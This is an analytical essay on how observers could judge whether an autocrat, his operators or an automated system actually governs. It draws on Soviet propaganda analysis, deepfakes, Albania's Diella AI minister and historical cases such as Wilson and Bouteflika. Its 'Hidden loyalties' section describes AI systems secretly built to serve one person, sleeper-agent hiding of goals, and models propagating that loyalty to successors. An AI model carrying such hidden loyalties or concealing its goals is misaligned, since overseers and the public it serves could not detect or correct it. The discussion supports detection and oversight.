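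George's method would survive better than Rush's, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the text. If a government prepares its public for a war, analysts may be able to infer the war from its broadcasts whether a general or a program planned it. They would go wrong only at the link in the chain labelled "leaders' estimates", if they assumed that the leaders had made those estimates. Unsigned editorials have the same limit. The 1989 *People's Daily* editorial reflected what Deng Xiaoping had told colleagues the day before, but an equally authoritative editorial could set out a policy that no leader had thought of.

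Even for predicting policy, analysts need a long record of past behaviour, and each new version of the software may make the old record less useful. The CIA's 1988 memo on method gives the example of China's 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft, issued in 1971. None of the previous 495 had led to retaliation, so an analyst could safely assume that this one wouldn't either. A simple rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace makes this more exact. If something has never happened in *n* trials, the rule estimates its chance in the next trial as:

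1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

After 495 harmless warnings, the estimate is about 0.2%. If a new system had written the last five, and the analyst could no longer rely on the earlier ones, the estimate would be 1 in 7, or about 14%. That figure is crude, since it ignores everything else known about China and the United States, but it shows how much confidence an analyst could lose when the author changes.

Unusual phrases would lose value as signals too. In December 1978, analysts found that China was warning Vietnam with threats it had not used since it invaded India in 1962. Chinese troops crossed the Vietnamese border two months later. A language model with access to the 1962 texts might reuse those threats because they seemed to fit, and a government that didn't check the draft carefully could alarm its neighbour by accident.

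The CIA memo described an earlier version of this problem. Analysts had traditionally assumed that leaders controlled the media and used them deliberately, so a departure from the usual line had to mean something. Under Gorbachev, Soviet newspapers began to publish a wider range of opinions, which put that assumption in doubt. Automated writing could undermine it even if the range of opinions stayed narrow, because some details would not be deliberate.

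Operators could also plant false signals. Rush's work and the CIA's files are public, so an operator could ask a language model for two newspaper articles that hint at a quarrel between the army and the party. Human propagandists could always do this, but software makes it much easier. The best protection is to look for consequences that are hard to fake. Khrushchev's capital letter became convincing evidence when the Central Committee adopted it and his authority grew. If three months of hints about a quarrel lead to no dismissals, transfers or changes in spending, the quarrel may be invented.

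Leaders sent hidden messages because their followers had something to offer. Rush (1957), in *Khrushchev and the Stalin Succession*, argued that power had spread well beyond the top leadership after Stalin's death. If officials no longer affected decisions, leaders would have less reason to court them, and the messages might eventually stop. But factional messages could also be absent because one man held all the power. In Stalin's last years, by Rush's account, the most important coded messages were the dictator's own pronouncements, because nobody else could compete with him.

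### Computing capacity and procurement

Soviet budgets showed which rival claims on resources had won. When Khrushchev raised defence spending in 1961, he also suspended a plan to cut the armed forces by 1.2 million, which pleased his marshals. The Berlin crisis gave him another reason, so the budget alone couldn't show how much the marshals had influenced him. In a government that depends on software, ministries would also compete for computing capacity. Outsiders can see some of that capacity because large data centres need substations, cooling equipment and imported chips, which appear in satellite images and customs records.

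The total amount of computing in a country is a poor guide to who governs it, because making decisions may need very little. Suppose a government makes 2,000 decisions a day and its system uses a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, on each. That comes to about 23,000 tokens a second. If one server can process 5,000 a second (an assumed figure), five servers would be enough. They would fit in a cupboard, and the country's largest data centre might be doing unrelated work, such as generating videos.

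Which computer systems get priority during a shortage would be more revealing. If a heat wave forces a country to switch off half its servers, somebody has to decide which services continue. If a system keeps running while the army's logistics and the central bank's computers slow down, the government probably cannot do without it, though hospital systems would also get priority.

Procurement documents can be more detailed than budgets because suppliers need to know what to build. Even secretive governments publish some of them to attract bids. In 2020 the online magazine ChinaFile used about 76,000 public procurement notices to trace how Chinese authorities were buying surveillance equipment. An observer could check these documents for the number of cases a system must handle, the number of staff accounts, and whether anyone has to approve the output. If a ministry orders software for 2,000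 cases a day and buys accounts for four reviewers, each reviewer will have less than a minute per case in an eight-hour day. But the most sensitive contracts will usually be secret, and a government may buy a feature it never uses.

### Administrator rights and update schedules

Access to a leader used to matter because it determined what he knew. In December 1922 the Central Committee made Stalin responsible for keeping the sick Lenin isolated from politics. Trotsky later recounted that when Lenin wanted to publish an article criticising part of the state apparatus, one official suggested printing a single dummy copy of *Pravda* to satisfy him. The party eventually published the article. A language model could produce a convincing newspaper for one reader every morning, and the most important person would then be whoever could change the model's instructions.

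Administrator rights let someone change a system's settings, read its records, and add or remove users. They are the nearest modern equivalent of control over who could visit Lenin. A technician whom the ruler has never met can change what all the system's summaries emphasise, and a minister who sees the ruler every day may only be delivering one of those summaries. It would still be worth watching who sees the ruler in person, because visitors can bring news that the system left out.

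The number of loyal administrators can mislead an observer who doesn't know how many of them must agree to a change. Suppose five people have administrator rights and any two of them can change the system's instructions. If the ruler appoints three, he has a majority, but the other two can still make changes without him. He needs four loyal administrators to prevent that. If changes required three people, his three would be enough.

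The ruler might be listed as the top administrator without ever having logged in or knowing how to. A better test is whether he can make a change without help from the people he might want to restrain. Outsiders will rarely see the list or the login records, so they would have to rely on contracts, job titles, defectors and occasional public disputes. Which technicians the security service guards most closely, or forbids to travel, may be a clue, although any government would protect people who knew its secrets.

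Update schedules are easier to observe. Operators often take a service offline for a few minutes to install a new version, and public notices may announce it. An outsider who recorded these interruptions could learn whether updates follow the ruler's calendar or the supplier's. A ruler who postpones an update to study its effects, while the old version keeps running, has more control than one whose ministries hurry to adapt when a foreign supplier changes the model on a fixed date. A pause before a party congress means little, because engineers commonly avoid changing important software just before a big event.

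All of these redirected signals are better evidence of who could steer the system than of whether the ruler still does. A confident autocrat would also buy computers, restrict administrator rights and test updates, perhaps more carefully than a weak one. The signals become much more useful during a conflict, such as when the ruler publicly demands a change and an observer can see how long the system takes to adopt it.

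### Leaks when nobody needs to be recruited

Accurate leaks about the October 1964 coup reached Khrushchev's children but didn't save him. Vasily Galyukov, a former KGB man, telephoned Khrushchev's son Sergei about a month beforehand, and a woman had called Khrushchev's daughter Rada with a similar warning some months earlier. Both children found the news hard to believe, and the one person Rada told persuaded her not to worry, according to RealClearHistory's *The Fall of Nikita Khrushchev* (2011).

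Coup plots leaked because they needed many participants. If a plot involves 50 people and each has an independent 3% chance of talking, there is about a 78% chance that at least one does. With five people, the chance falls to about 14%. A gradual handoff of decisions to software might need no plotters, so there would be no plot to leak. Technicians and officials could still reveal how the system worked, but they might not think they had a secret worth telling.

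Leaked recordings are also easier to forge now. Khrushchev's memoirs reached the West as 180 hours of tape, and according to Nieman Reports, the publisher vouched for them in 1970 as an authentic record of his words. A recorded voice was fairly good evidence then, since nobody could have faked that much speech convincingly. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so similar tapes would need other evidence that they were authentic. A leaked record is most convincing when it contains details that outsiders can check later, such as the date of a future update.

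### Video as proof of life

Regimes staged proof of their leaders' health long before AI. In February 1985 Soviet television showed Konstantin Chernenko, the ailing party leader, voting in a mock polling station set up near his sickbed. He died two weeks later. The broadcast was deceptive, but it did show that he was alive and could stand with help. Video no longer proves even that, because software can generate or alter it.

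Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose a ruler hasn't appeared for weeks and an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that he is incapacitated. A healthy ruler's government would release a convincing new video 80% of the time. Without synthetic video, an incapacitated ruler's government could do so only 2% of the time, so a new video would lower the observer's estimate from 30% to about 1%. If synthetic video raised that 2% to 60%, the same video would lower the estimate only to about 24%.

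The lack of a video would also become less informative. When fakes were hard to make, it would have raised the estimate from 30% to about 68%. With good fakes available, it would raise the estimate only to about 46%, because some governments with something to hide would have released a fake video.

Fake videos of leaders already exist, though many come from their enemies. In March 2022 hackers placed a video on a Ukrainian news site in which Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and he answered the same day with a video of his own. In June 2023 hackers broadcast in Russian border regions a fake address by Vladimir Putin announcing martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin quickly denied it. Both leaders had working governments and a strong wish to correct the record. Nobody could count on a correction if the people around an absent ruler had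 made the fake.

A leader's own supporters can also speak for him. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, used a clone of his voice to deliver a speech at an online rally. The party disclosed this and said Khan had approved the text from prison. The audience could tell the voice was artificial, but had to take the party's word for what he had approved. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, a politician from Suharto's old party released an AI video of the former dictator, who died in 2008, urging people to vote.

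A live conversation is better evidence than a recording, but video calls are no longer reliable either. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including a supposed senior executive, were fakes. A foreign president who wants to know whether another leader is alive should send someone to meet him, preferably someone who knows him well and can bring up a private memory. The meeting could establish that he was alert, but it would be much weaker evidence of whether anyone followed his orders afterwards.

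Observers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a real video. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. His government released a New Year's address in which his face and movements looked strange, and some opponents called it a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later, citing the address as a reason to doubt he could govern. Forensic examiners found no clear evidence of manipulation, and the stroke could explain his appearance. Bongo returned to public events later in 2019 and remained president until another coup removed him in 2023.

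## Telling rule by a machine from rule by the people who run it

An observer with good evidence that a ruler no longer makes decisions may still be wrong about who or what does. Every sign so far could also mean that people have taken the ruler's power and exercise it through the automated system. If 2,000 decrees go out in a day, an engineer may have settled most of them in one afternoon by writing the system's rules. A small team that configures the drafting software for every ministry would produce consistent policy with no public author. If the team changes the software's instructions overnight, ministers will face a policy reversal they can't explain. When a government dismisses the staff who check the system's output, whoever can still change its settings gains power.

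The two explanations call for different responses. A foreign government that wants to prevent a war needs to know whether to negotiate with a general, threaten a company with sanctions or work out the software's objective.

Operators hold real authority if they get their way whenever they want a different decision from the one the system would make. The system holds it if its decisions stand even though the people around it would prefer others, perhaps because nobody understands it well enough to change it on purpose. Many real cases would fall in between. For example, an engineer who maintains a pension program could change the country's pensions but may have no opinion about them and never look at them.

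### Who else might be in charge

Engineers inside the government are the obvious suspects, because they can edit the system's instructions and few other people would notice. But they would probably need a powerful protector, because they command no soldiers and a ruler who suspects them can have them arrested.

A security chief could be that protector. He could also steer the system without changing its settings, since his service writes many of the reports it relies on. If his officers report that a rival general is meeting foreign agents, even a neutral system may recommend dismissing the general.

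A supplier decides when to update the model and what to change, and the ruler can't dismiss a foreign company's engineers. However, a company that sells to many governments would lose most of those customers if it were caught manipulating one. A foreign state might pressure a supplier based in its territory or recruit one of the engineers. That state would have little interest in most of what the government does and may care only about a military base, a pipeline and a few votes at the United Nations, so a count of ordinary decisions would miss its influence.

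| Possible holder of power | Who gains | Whose enemies fall | What happens when new operators arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government engineers | Their agency and their business friends | Auditors and rival IT departments | Policy changes, even with the same model |
| Security chief | His service and his allies | Rival generals, and ministers who supervise him | Little changes while he picks the replacements |
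| Supplier | The company, through renewals and exemptions | Competitors and regulators | Little changes until the government changes company |
| Foreign state | That state, on a few important matters | Its critics and exiles | Little changes if the new people or model come under the same state |
| The ruler after all | His family and supporters | His own | Little changes, because he gives the same orders |
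| The automated system | No human group consistently | Possibly anyone who tries to restrict it | Little changes while the model stays the same |

Finding that policy survived a change of staff isn't enough to show rule by a machine, because five of the six explanations allow for that, as the last column shows.

Evidence about who gains is easier to collect, but an observer needs to know how often a group would gain by chance. Suppose companies linked to the security chief make up 10% of the qualified bidders for government contracts. They should win about three contracts in 30. The probability of winning nine or more by chance is about 1 in 500. An observer who checked ten groups of that size would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one such result, so it is better to choose the group before counting its wins. Linked companies may also win more often because they are bigger or more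 experienced.

These groups can work together, so an observer who looks for a single culprit may miss an alliance between, say, an engineer, a businessman and a police officer. Albanian prosecutors allege a similar alliance at the agency that built the country's AI minister.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella is a good case for asking who controls a machine, because it had a title, an official superior and known operators. But Albania is a democracy with active prosecutors, so the case can't show how an autocrat loses power.

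Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Anliker, a journalist at the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, writes that the first version answered questions and guided people through online services, and that a later one had a talking avatar in northern Albanian dress. As a minister, Diella would oversee public tenders and assess each bid independently, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's summary. Rama promised that tenders would become "100% free of corruption".

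Diella had less legal authority than the announcement suggested. Tirana Times (2025) reported that President Bajram Begaj's decree on the new government made Rama directly responsible for Diella, so a human still answered for what the system did. Nearly a year later, the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, and Rama was saying that it would eventually help with this work, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

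The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft's help, and Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, adds that Diella used technology from OpenAI. AKSHI also runs e-Albania and several state databases, and it reports directly to Prime Minister Rama. Rama, the agency's managers and the two American companies could therefore all, in principle, have influenced what Diella did.

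In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecution office, SPAK, announced a case against AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, who were put under house arrest. According to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*, SPAK accuses two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of creating a criminal group to manipulate the agency's tenders, including through violence and hostage-taking. Prosecutors say the suspects forced competing companies to withdraw complaints so that preselected companies would win, Tirana Times reported. IntelliNews, citing the investigative network OCCRP, reports that the alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes and that prosecutors suspect the group of kidnapping and threatening to kill a technology entrepreneur.

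As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but had not indicted anyone. A court had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash linked to the alleged scheme. Prosecutors were examining 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to The Levant Files' *Albania's Intelligence Chief Placed Under House Arrest as IT Contracts Probe Widens* (2026), which stresses that this is the contracts' value, not a sum anyone is known to have stolen.

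Police arrested Agasi on August 26 after months on the run. On September 21 a special court ordered house arrest for Vlora Hyseni, the intelligence chief, on suspicion that she had disclosed secret information and helped Agasi while he was wanted. Rama then removed her from the post. According to The Levant Files, citing local reporting, Hyseni acknowledged contact with Agasi but told investigators that he collaborated with her service. She appealed against the house arrest, and in November prosecutors were considering organised crime charges against her, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's Former Spy Chief Faces New Corruption and Money Laundering Investigation* (2026).

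Karçanaj was still under investigation in November. The High Court had replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. All the suspects are legally innocent unless a court convicts them. Rama was still promoting Diella, and told the UN General Assembly in September that it made the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

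### Whether Diella was the figurehead

Some critics think Diella was a front for the people behind it. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls it a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money. If that were right, the machine would be the figurehead and people would be making the decisions.

The evidence doesn't go that far. The tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's own development, and the alleged methods were threats, sham bids and false invoices, which don't require a chatbot. The New York Times asked whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption, in an article that Alfapress republished in translation. This is a reasonable worry, but nobody appears to have shown that it happened. A more mundane explanation is that Rama announced the minister long before anyone had worked out how it would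 do the job. Both explanations fit what outsiders can see, which is that Diella has an impressive title and no documented tender decisions.

Strictly speaking, Diella doesn't qualify as a figurehead either, because the decree left responsibility for it with Rama. Whether Rama controlled the people who ran it is a separate question. Arben Ahmetaj, a former deputy prime minister, called AKSHI "Rama's private playground", according to *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* on The Albanian Mechanism, a critical blog. Prosecutors describe something closer to a group of officials and businessmen using the agency for their own profit. Both accounts could be partly true, because a prime minister can firmly control an agency's political work without knowing who wins its contracts. Hoxhaj, an expert quoted in the New York Times article, noted that the government had not interfered in the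 investigation.

An autocrat could blame a machine minister for unpopular decisions he had made himself, which would make his government look more automated than it was. An official statement that "the algorithm decided" is therefore poor evidence that it did. A decision that the algorithm made and the ruler's circle disliked would be better evidence.

### Hidden loyalties

Besides changing the system's settings or data, the operators could build it to favour someone from the start. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* calls this a secret loyalty. Such a system would appear to serve the law or its official master while covertly advancing the interests of a person or small group. Unlike with an openly loyal AI workforce, the ruler wouldn't know whom the system favours.

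Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of building secret loyalties into AI systems, though government officials or foreign adversaries might also do so. Its most worrying scenario begins with a company whose chief executive has replaced the staff with AI systems loyal to him alone. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, that generation designs the one after it, and the armed forces eventually buy the resulting systems. No other human needs to know about the plan, so nobody else could leak it.

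A few compromised systems could also spread the loyalty widely, because a government may run thousands of copies of the same model. Every ministry that uses the model would have the same problem, whereas a spy in the finance ministry may pose no threat to the defence ministry.

Forethought bases its claim that this is possible on proof-of-concept demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. These demonstrations show that a system can conceal a goal in an experiment, but not that it could run a government for years without raising suspicion. Forethought also expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially if the company that built the system is technically far ahead of the people inspecting it. A small autocracy that buys its AI abroad would normally be at that disadvantage.

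A model with a hidden loyalty to someone would make a government look as though a machine ruled it. The ruler could dismiss every engineer and policy would continue as before, because the preference is in the model. The new engineers could truthfully say they had changed nothing. The person who benefits might hold no office, never log in and live in another country. If the loyalty affected decisions only in a succession crisis, reviewing 10,000 ordinary decisions might not reveal it.

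Forethought recommends that developers audit their models, training data and training code, and that their security measures hold up even against senior executives. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, which would let an observer compare the suppliers' systems. Suppose three systems assess the same 200 tenders, and one disagrees with the other two on 30. If 24 of those disagreements help the same company, somebody should examine that system, though it may only have learned from old files in which that company did well. The comparison doesn't work if all three suppliers built on the same underlying model.

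### Replacing the operators or the model

The most direct way to distinguish the operators' power from the system's is to change either the operators or the system and keep the other the same. A ruler could do this deliberately, but an outsider has to wait for an operator to be arrested or resign, or for a scheduled update to the system.

Suppose a ministry regularly makes 40 kinds of decision, such as how many grain permits to issue, and normally changes its approach to about four of them every six months. In January the ruler replaces the engineers but keeps the model, and over the next six months the ministry changes its approach to five. In July the new engineers install a different model, and the ministry changes its approach to 18. The model probably influenced the decisions more than the engineers did. If the two figures were reversed, the engineers would be the more likely influence.

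| After new operators | After a new model | Most likely source of policy | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy changes | Policy stays | The operators | The ruler appointed them to change policy |
| Policy stays | Policy changes | The model, or whoever shaped it | The ruler chose the new model for its policies |
| Policy changes | Policy changes | Operators and model both matter | A crisis forced both sets of changes |
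| Policy stays | Policy stays | The ruler, or whoever supplies the data | Engineers kept the old settings and matched the new model to the old one |

The alternative in the last row is quite likely. New engineers often leave inherited settings alone for fear of breaking something, so a dismissed engineer's instructions could keep shaping a country's policy for years. Engineers also commonly test a new version against past decisions and adjust it until the answers match. Policy would then stay the same after both the engineers and the system were replaced, even though the ruler had chosen none of it.

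The operator test therefore works best when the new operators want different results and try to get them. If they rewrite the instructions to favour small farmers and small farmers start getting permits, the operators can direct the system. If the permits still go to large estates after three rewrites, something else is determining who gets them. It could be the model, as when Elon Musk spent hours trying and failing to correct Grok through its instructions, or a land registry that lists only large estates.

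Changing supplier is a poor test because it replaces the model and the engineers at the same time, and may also bring in the influence of another foreign state. Swapping models can also miss a hidden loyalty if the new model is derived from the old one, or if an AI system with the same loyalty helped to build it.

Sudden arrests are more useful, since prosecutors don't usually time them to suit a change of policy. Albania came close to providing both tests. Diella became a minister in September 2025 while AKSHI's old managers were still in place, and the case against them became public in December. An observer could compare AKSHI's tenders before September, between September and December, and after the managers left, looking at how many companies bid, how many complained and who won. If the pattern changed only in the last period, the managers probably mattered more than the new minister.

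The comparison would still be weak. Few tenders would fall within three months, and Diella may have had no part in any of them. Companies and officials would behave more carefully once they knew prosecutors were watching, whoever was in charge. In most autocracies no independent prosecutor would have brought the case, and the ruler would decide which operators to arrest, so the arrests might be part of a change in policy.

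### Outcomes that benefit nobody

If operators are secretly in charge, some of them should benefit from the policies, so policies that harm every faction may be a sign of rule by the machine. If a new rule costs the army money, embarrasses the security service, loses the supplier a contract and makes the ruler unpopular, it is hard to see which of them would have wanted it. A machine pursuing a badly written objective, or one of its own, might produce such rules regularly.

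Outcomes that hurt everyone involved don't necessarily indicate rule by a machine, because incompetent people produce them too. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, hurt both welfare recipients and the government that ran it. Factions can also reach a compromise that leaves them all worse off, or start a fight that each expected to win.

An observer would learn little from one policy that benefits nobody. Suppose, for illustration, that the observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a machine is in control, and that 20% of major policies benefit nobody when people govern, compared with 30% when a machine governs. One such policy would raise the observer's estimate to about 7%. Ten would be stronger evidence, but only if they were independent, and a single foolish minister could be responsible for all ten.

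Errors that consistently help meet one target might come from a machine's objective rather than from carelessness, but officials with a target produce the same pattern. Careless officials should make errors of many kinds, while a system told to reduce hospital waiting lists might keep finding new ways to remove patients from them. Soviet factory managers did something similar when they met their quotas with goods that nobody wanted.

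The observer may also have overlooked someone who benefits. A policy that hurts every domestic faction could benefit a foreign state, or a businessman with undiscovered ties to the engineers. Even a policy that seems to benefit only the system, such as giving it more computing power or more ministries to run, brings money to the system's supplier and bigger budgets to the agency that maintains it.

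## Testing the signs on human rulers whose power was in doubt

There is no known case of software displacing a ruler, but relatives, doctors and generals have governed in rulers' names. In a few of those cases, enough evidence came out later to check whether the proposed signs would have worked.

### Woodrow Wilson after his stroke

On October 2, 1919, a stroke paralysed President Woodrow Wilson's left side while he was fighting to get the Senate to approve the Treaty of Versailles, which would have taken the United States into the League of Nations. Wilson led a democracy rather than an autocracy, but his case is unusually well documented.

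*Dr. Dercum's Memoranda* (Dercum, 1919), by the neurologist who examined Wilson that afternoon, describes his left arm and leg as completely limp. Wilson answered questions slowly but sensibly, and by October 18 he was answering "readily, cheerfully and accurately". Dercum told Wilson's wife, Edith, and his daughter Margaret what was wrong, but Wilson's doctor, Cary Grayson, gave the public only general statements.

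Outsiders could still see signs that Wilson's illness was affecting his work. On October 21, 1919, a cable in the Auckland Star, *Wilson's Illness*, reported that bills were becoming law daily because the president had not acted on them within the ten days the Constitution allows. HistoryNet counts 28 such bills. Officials got memos back with notes in Edith Wilson's handwriting. Wilson's secretary, Joseph Tumulty, wrote the president's annual message to Congress, and the Speaker of the House said he saw no trace of Wilson in it. In December the secretary of state, Robert Lansing, admitted to a Senate committee that he had not spoken to the president since September.

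One outsider came close to the diagnosis within ten days. The Boston Herald's *Sen. Moses Says Wilson Had Cerebral Lesion but "May Live"* (1919) printed a letter in which George Moses, a Republican senator, wrote that Wilson had a brain lesion and would never again be a "material force or factor in anything". The newspaper also consulted a Boston psychiatrist, who pointed out that Louis Pasteur had done some of his most important research after a brain lesion. Wilson's illness alone therefore didn't establish who was governing.

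Wilson vetoed the Volstead Act, which enforced Prohibition, less than four weeks after his stroke. Historians generally think that Tumulty wrote the veto message, but a newspaper reader could reasonably have taken the veto as proof that Wilson was back at work.

### The senators at the bedside

Albert Fall, a Republican senator from New Mexico, had shouted in the Senate that "Mrs. Wilson is president." In December 1919 Mexico was holding an American consular agent, and the Foreign Relations Committee used this as a reason to send Fall and a Democrat, Gilbert Hitchcock, to ask for the president's views. Everyone understood that they were going to inspect him. Fall said the meeting could wait a few days, but Tumulty insisted on holding it that afternoon, December 5.

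Smithsonian magazine's *How Edith Wilson Kept Herself—and Her Husband—in the White House* describes how Edith, Grayson, Tumulty and a party publicist staged the senators' visit. They covered Wilson's left side with a blanket, put the Senate's report on Mexico within reach of his good hand, and placed the senators' chairs so that they would see little of his left side. Ike Hoover, the White House usher, recalled that the bed was in shadow and that a visitor from a well-lit room could hardly see anything. But Grayson (1919), in *Fall and Hitchcock Interview with the President on the Peace Treaty*, wrote that Wilson had ordered every electric light turned on. Hoover is probably the better witness, because Grayson had spent two months issuing misleading bulletins.

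Wilson performed very well. When Fall told him they had all been praying for him, he replied, "Which way, senator?" After about 45 minutes, Fall told reporters that the president was "in excellent trim, both mentally and physically". People believed Fall because he had wanted to find the opposite. Fox (1919), in *President Wilson, Mind Alert, Jokes With Hitchcock and Fall*, called Fall a man whose worst enemy could not accuse him of deception.

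Fall was probably honest, but he had tested only whether Wilson could hold a conversation on a subject announced in advance, in a room Wilson's staff had arranged. HistoryNet reports that Fall also did most of the talking. Fox noted that Wilson's handshake disproved a rumour that his right hand was paralysed. The paralysed hand was actually his left, and disproving the rumour made the true story harder to believe.

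Doubts about Wilson's mind returned ten days later, when a cable of December 15, preserved in Papers Past's *President Wilson*, reported that the treaty deadlock and his passivity had revived them. In February 1920 one of his doctors gave a diagnosis to the Baltimore Sun. *Public Diagnosis Vexes President*, a clipping kept by Dercum (1920), described how angry this had made Wilson. The White House never admitted the stroke. Grayson's family kept the medical records in filing cabinets until about 1990, when the historian Arthur Link received them, according to Krattenmaker's account in Princeton's alumni magazine.

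### How much Wilson still decided

Few rulers have faced stronger agenda control than Woodrow Wilson did after his stroke. His wife, Edith, later wrote that she never made "a single decision regarding the disposition of public affairs" and chose only what was important enough to show him. *The Stroke That Secretly Paralyzed a President* (Klein, 2025) quotes the biographer John Milton Cooper's answer: "Whoever controls access to the president to some extent is president." Edith Wilson also made cabinet secretaries submit questions that her husband could answer with yes or no.

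But Wilson refused to compromise on the treaty, the matter he cared about most, even when Edith begged him to. The Senate rejected it for the last time in March 1920. Edith was his gatekeeper, but his wishes prevailed over hers here. This account comes largely from her memoir, and she had a reason to show that he was in charge. Link and others also think that disease had made him more rigid, so it may have helped to form those wishes. He seems to have been absent on other matters. HistoryNet finds no indication that he knew of the Palmer raids, in which his attorney general rounded up suspected communists. Wilson was probably a figurehead for only parts of his government.

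Wilson himself wondered how much real authority he had left. *Cary T. Grayson Diary* (Grayson, 1920) records a conversation at two in the morning in April, in which Wilson said that he should hand over to the vice president if he was "only half-efficient". Grayson replied that Wilson was doing more than he realised, and felt out of touch because he was running his office "by correspondence". Grayson had by then been hiding Wilson's condition for six months. A ruler who asked his briefing system how much authority he still had would have a similar problem.

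### Abdelaziz Bouteflika and the nineteen

Abdelaziz Bouteflika had been president of Algeria for 14 years when he had a stroke in April 2013. He spent nearly three months in hospital in France, came home in a wheelchair and hardly spoke in public again. In 2014 he won a fourth term, officially with more than 81% of the vote, without campaigning in person. After that, Algerians mostly saw short television clips of him with foreign visitors and heard other people read out his letters. At some ceremonies a framed portrait took his place.

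Many people suspected that President Abdelaziz Bouteflika's brother and adviser, Saïd, was running Algeria. Yet some decisions looked like the president's own. In September 2015 he retired General Mohamed Mediène, who had led the military intelligence service for 25 years and whom many Algerians considered more powerful than any president. The decree would have been the same whether Bouteflika was finishing a struggle he had started before he fell ill or Saïd and the army chief, Ahmed Gaïd Salah, were using his signature to get rid of a rival.

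Two months later nineteen public figures asked to meet him. They included Louisa Hanoune, who led the Workers' Party, Zohra Drif, a veteran of the war of independence, and Khalida Toumi, who had been his culture minister. They doubted that he knew about decisions the government was taking in his name and wanted to ask him. This was a better test than the one Fall had applied to Wilson, because a man who can joke with visitors may still not know what he has recently signed.

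The presidency never granted the meeting. Taken alone, the refusal means little, since a healthy president might also decline to let his critics examine him. But the presidency continued to admit foreign guests. François Hollande, the French president, praised Bouteflika's mental alertness after a visit in June 2015. In April 2016 the French prime minister, Manuel Valls, posted a photograph in which Bouteflika looked dazed. Foreign leaders had diplomatic reasons to be polite and were unlikely to ask about a clause in the budget. It is more suspicious for a ruler's staff to admit strangers while turning away old comrades who know what to ask than to admit nobody.

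The government also made at least one abrupt reversal. In 2017 a new prime minister, Abdelmadjid Tebboune, moved against businessmen close to the presidency and lost his job after less than three months in office.

In February 2019 a letter in Bouteflika's name announced that he would run for a fifth term. Enormous protests followed, and another letter withdrew his candidacy. On April 2 Gaïd Salah said that people with no authority to do so had issued the previous day's statement in the president's name. Bouteflika resigned that evening. Khaled Nezzar, a former defence minister, then said that Saïd had consulted him about dismissing the army chief and had plainly been in charge. A military court convicted Saïd of conspiring against the state and the army, but he was acquitted of those charges in 2021. Bouteflika died later that year, and Algerians still disagree about who made which decisions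 after 2013.

### Mojtaba Khamenei in 2026

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in an air strike on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack. About a week later a council of clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. By June 4 the new leader had issued around a dozen written statements, but nobody outside his circle had seen him, according to *Is Iran's new supreme leader taking up the reins of power?*, an AFP report on Space War. President Masoud Pezeshkian and a senior general said they had met him. Donald Trump called him "involved, absolutely". Farzan Sabet, an Iran specialist in Geneva, thought Mojtaba probably oversaw the general direction of policy, likely with help from his office.

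In July he missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral. According to The Week's *Security threats or severe injuries?* (2026), officials cited threats to his security, while other reports described severe burns and leg wounds, which the authorities played down as superficial. The security explanation is strong because a strike had just killed his predecessor. But Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, add that he did not even issue a written message, which the danger explains less well.

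On August 8 the Iranian news agency Mehr released a video of Mojtaba Khamenei talking with several people. Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) noted that it gave no date, place or names, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei* put its length at under 15 seconds. Even if the video was real, it couldn't show that he was well in August, because it was undated. A healthy leader could have mentioned that week's news, which would have made the video much more useful, with no downside except perhaps some risk of revealing his location.

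Accounts of who makes the decisions in Iran continued to conflict. A week after the video, Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026) reported that Israeli officials believed the Supreme Leader was alive but badly wounded, and that former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures thought the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, might now dominate key decisions. In September, i24NEWS's *Iran's unseen Supreme Leader fuels doubts as hard-liners expand influence* (2026) summarised a similar New York Times report. Israel was at war with Iran this year, so its officials are hardly neutral, and Iranian officials have an equally obvious reason to say he is in command.

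Oghbai (2026) wrote on December 2, in *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei's Religious Credentials*, that the clerical establishment was still working to establish Mojtaba's religious standing. Oghbai writes for an exiled opposition group that wants to overthrow the regime. Generals who needed a respectable name on their orders would have reason to make this effort, but so would a new leader building up his own position. Ali Khamenei also lacked the usual clerical rank when he took office in 1989. His supporters built it up afterwards, and he ruled for more than 36 years.

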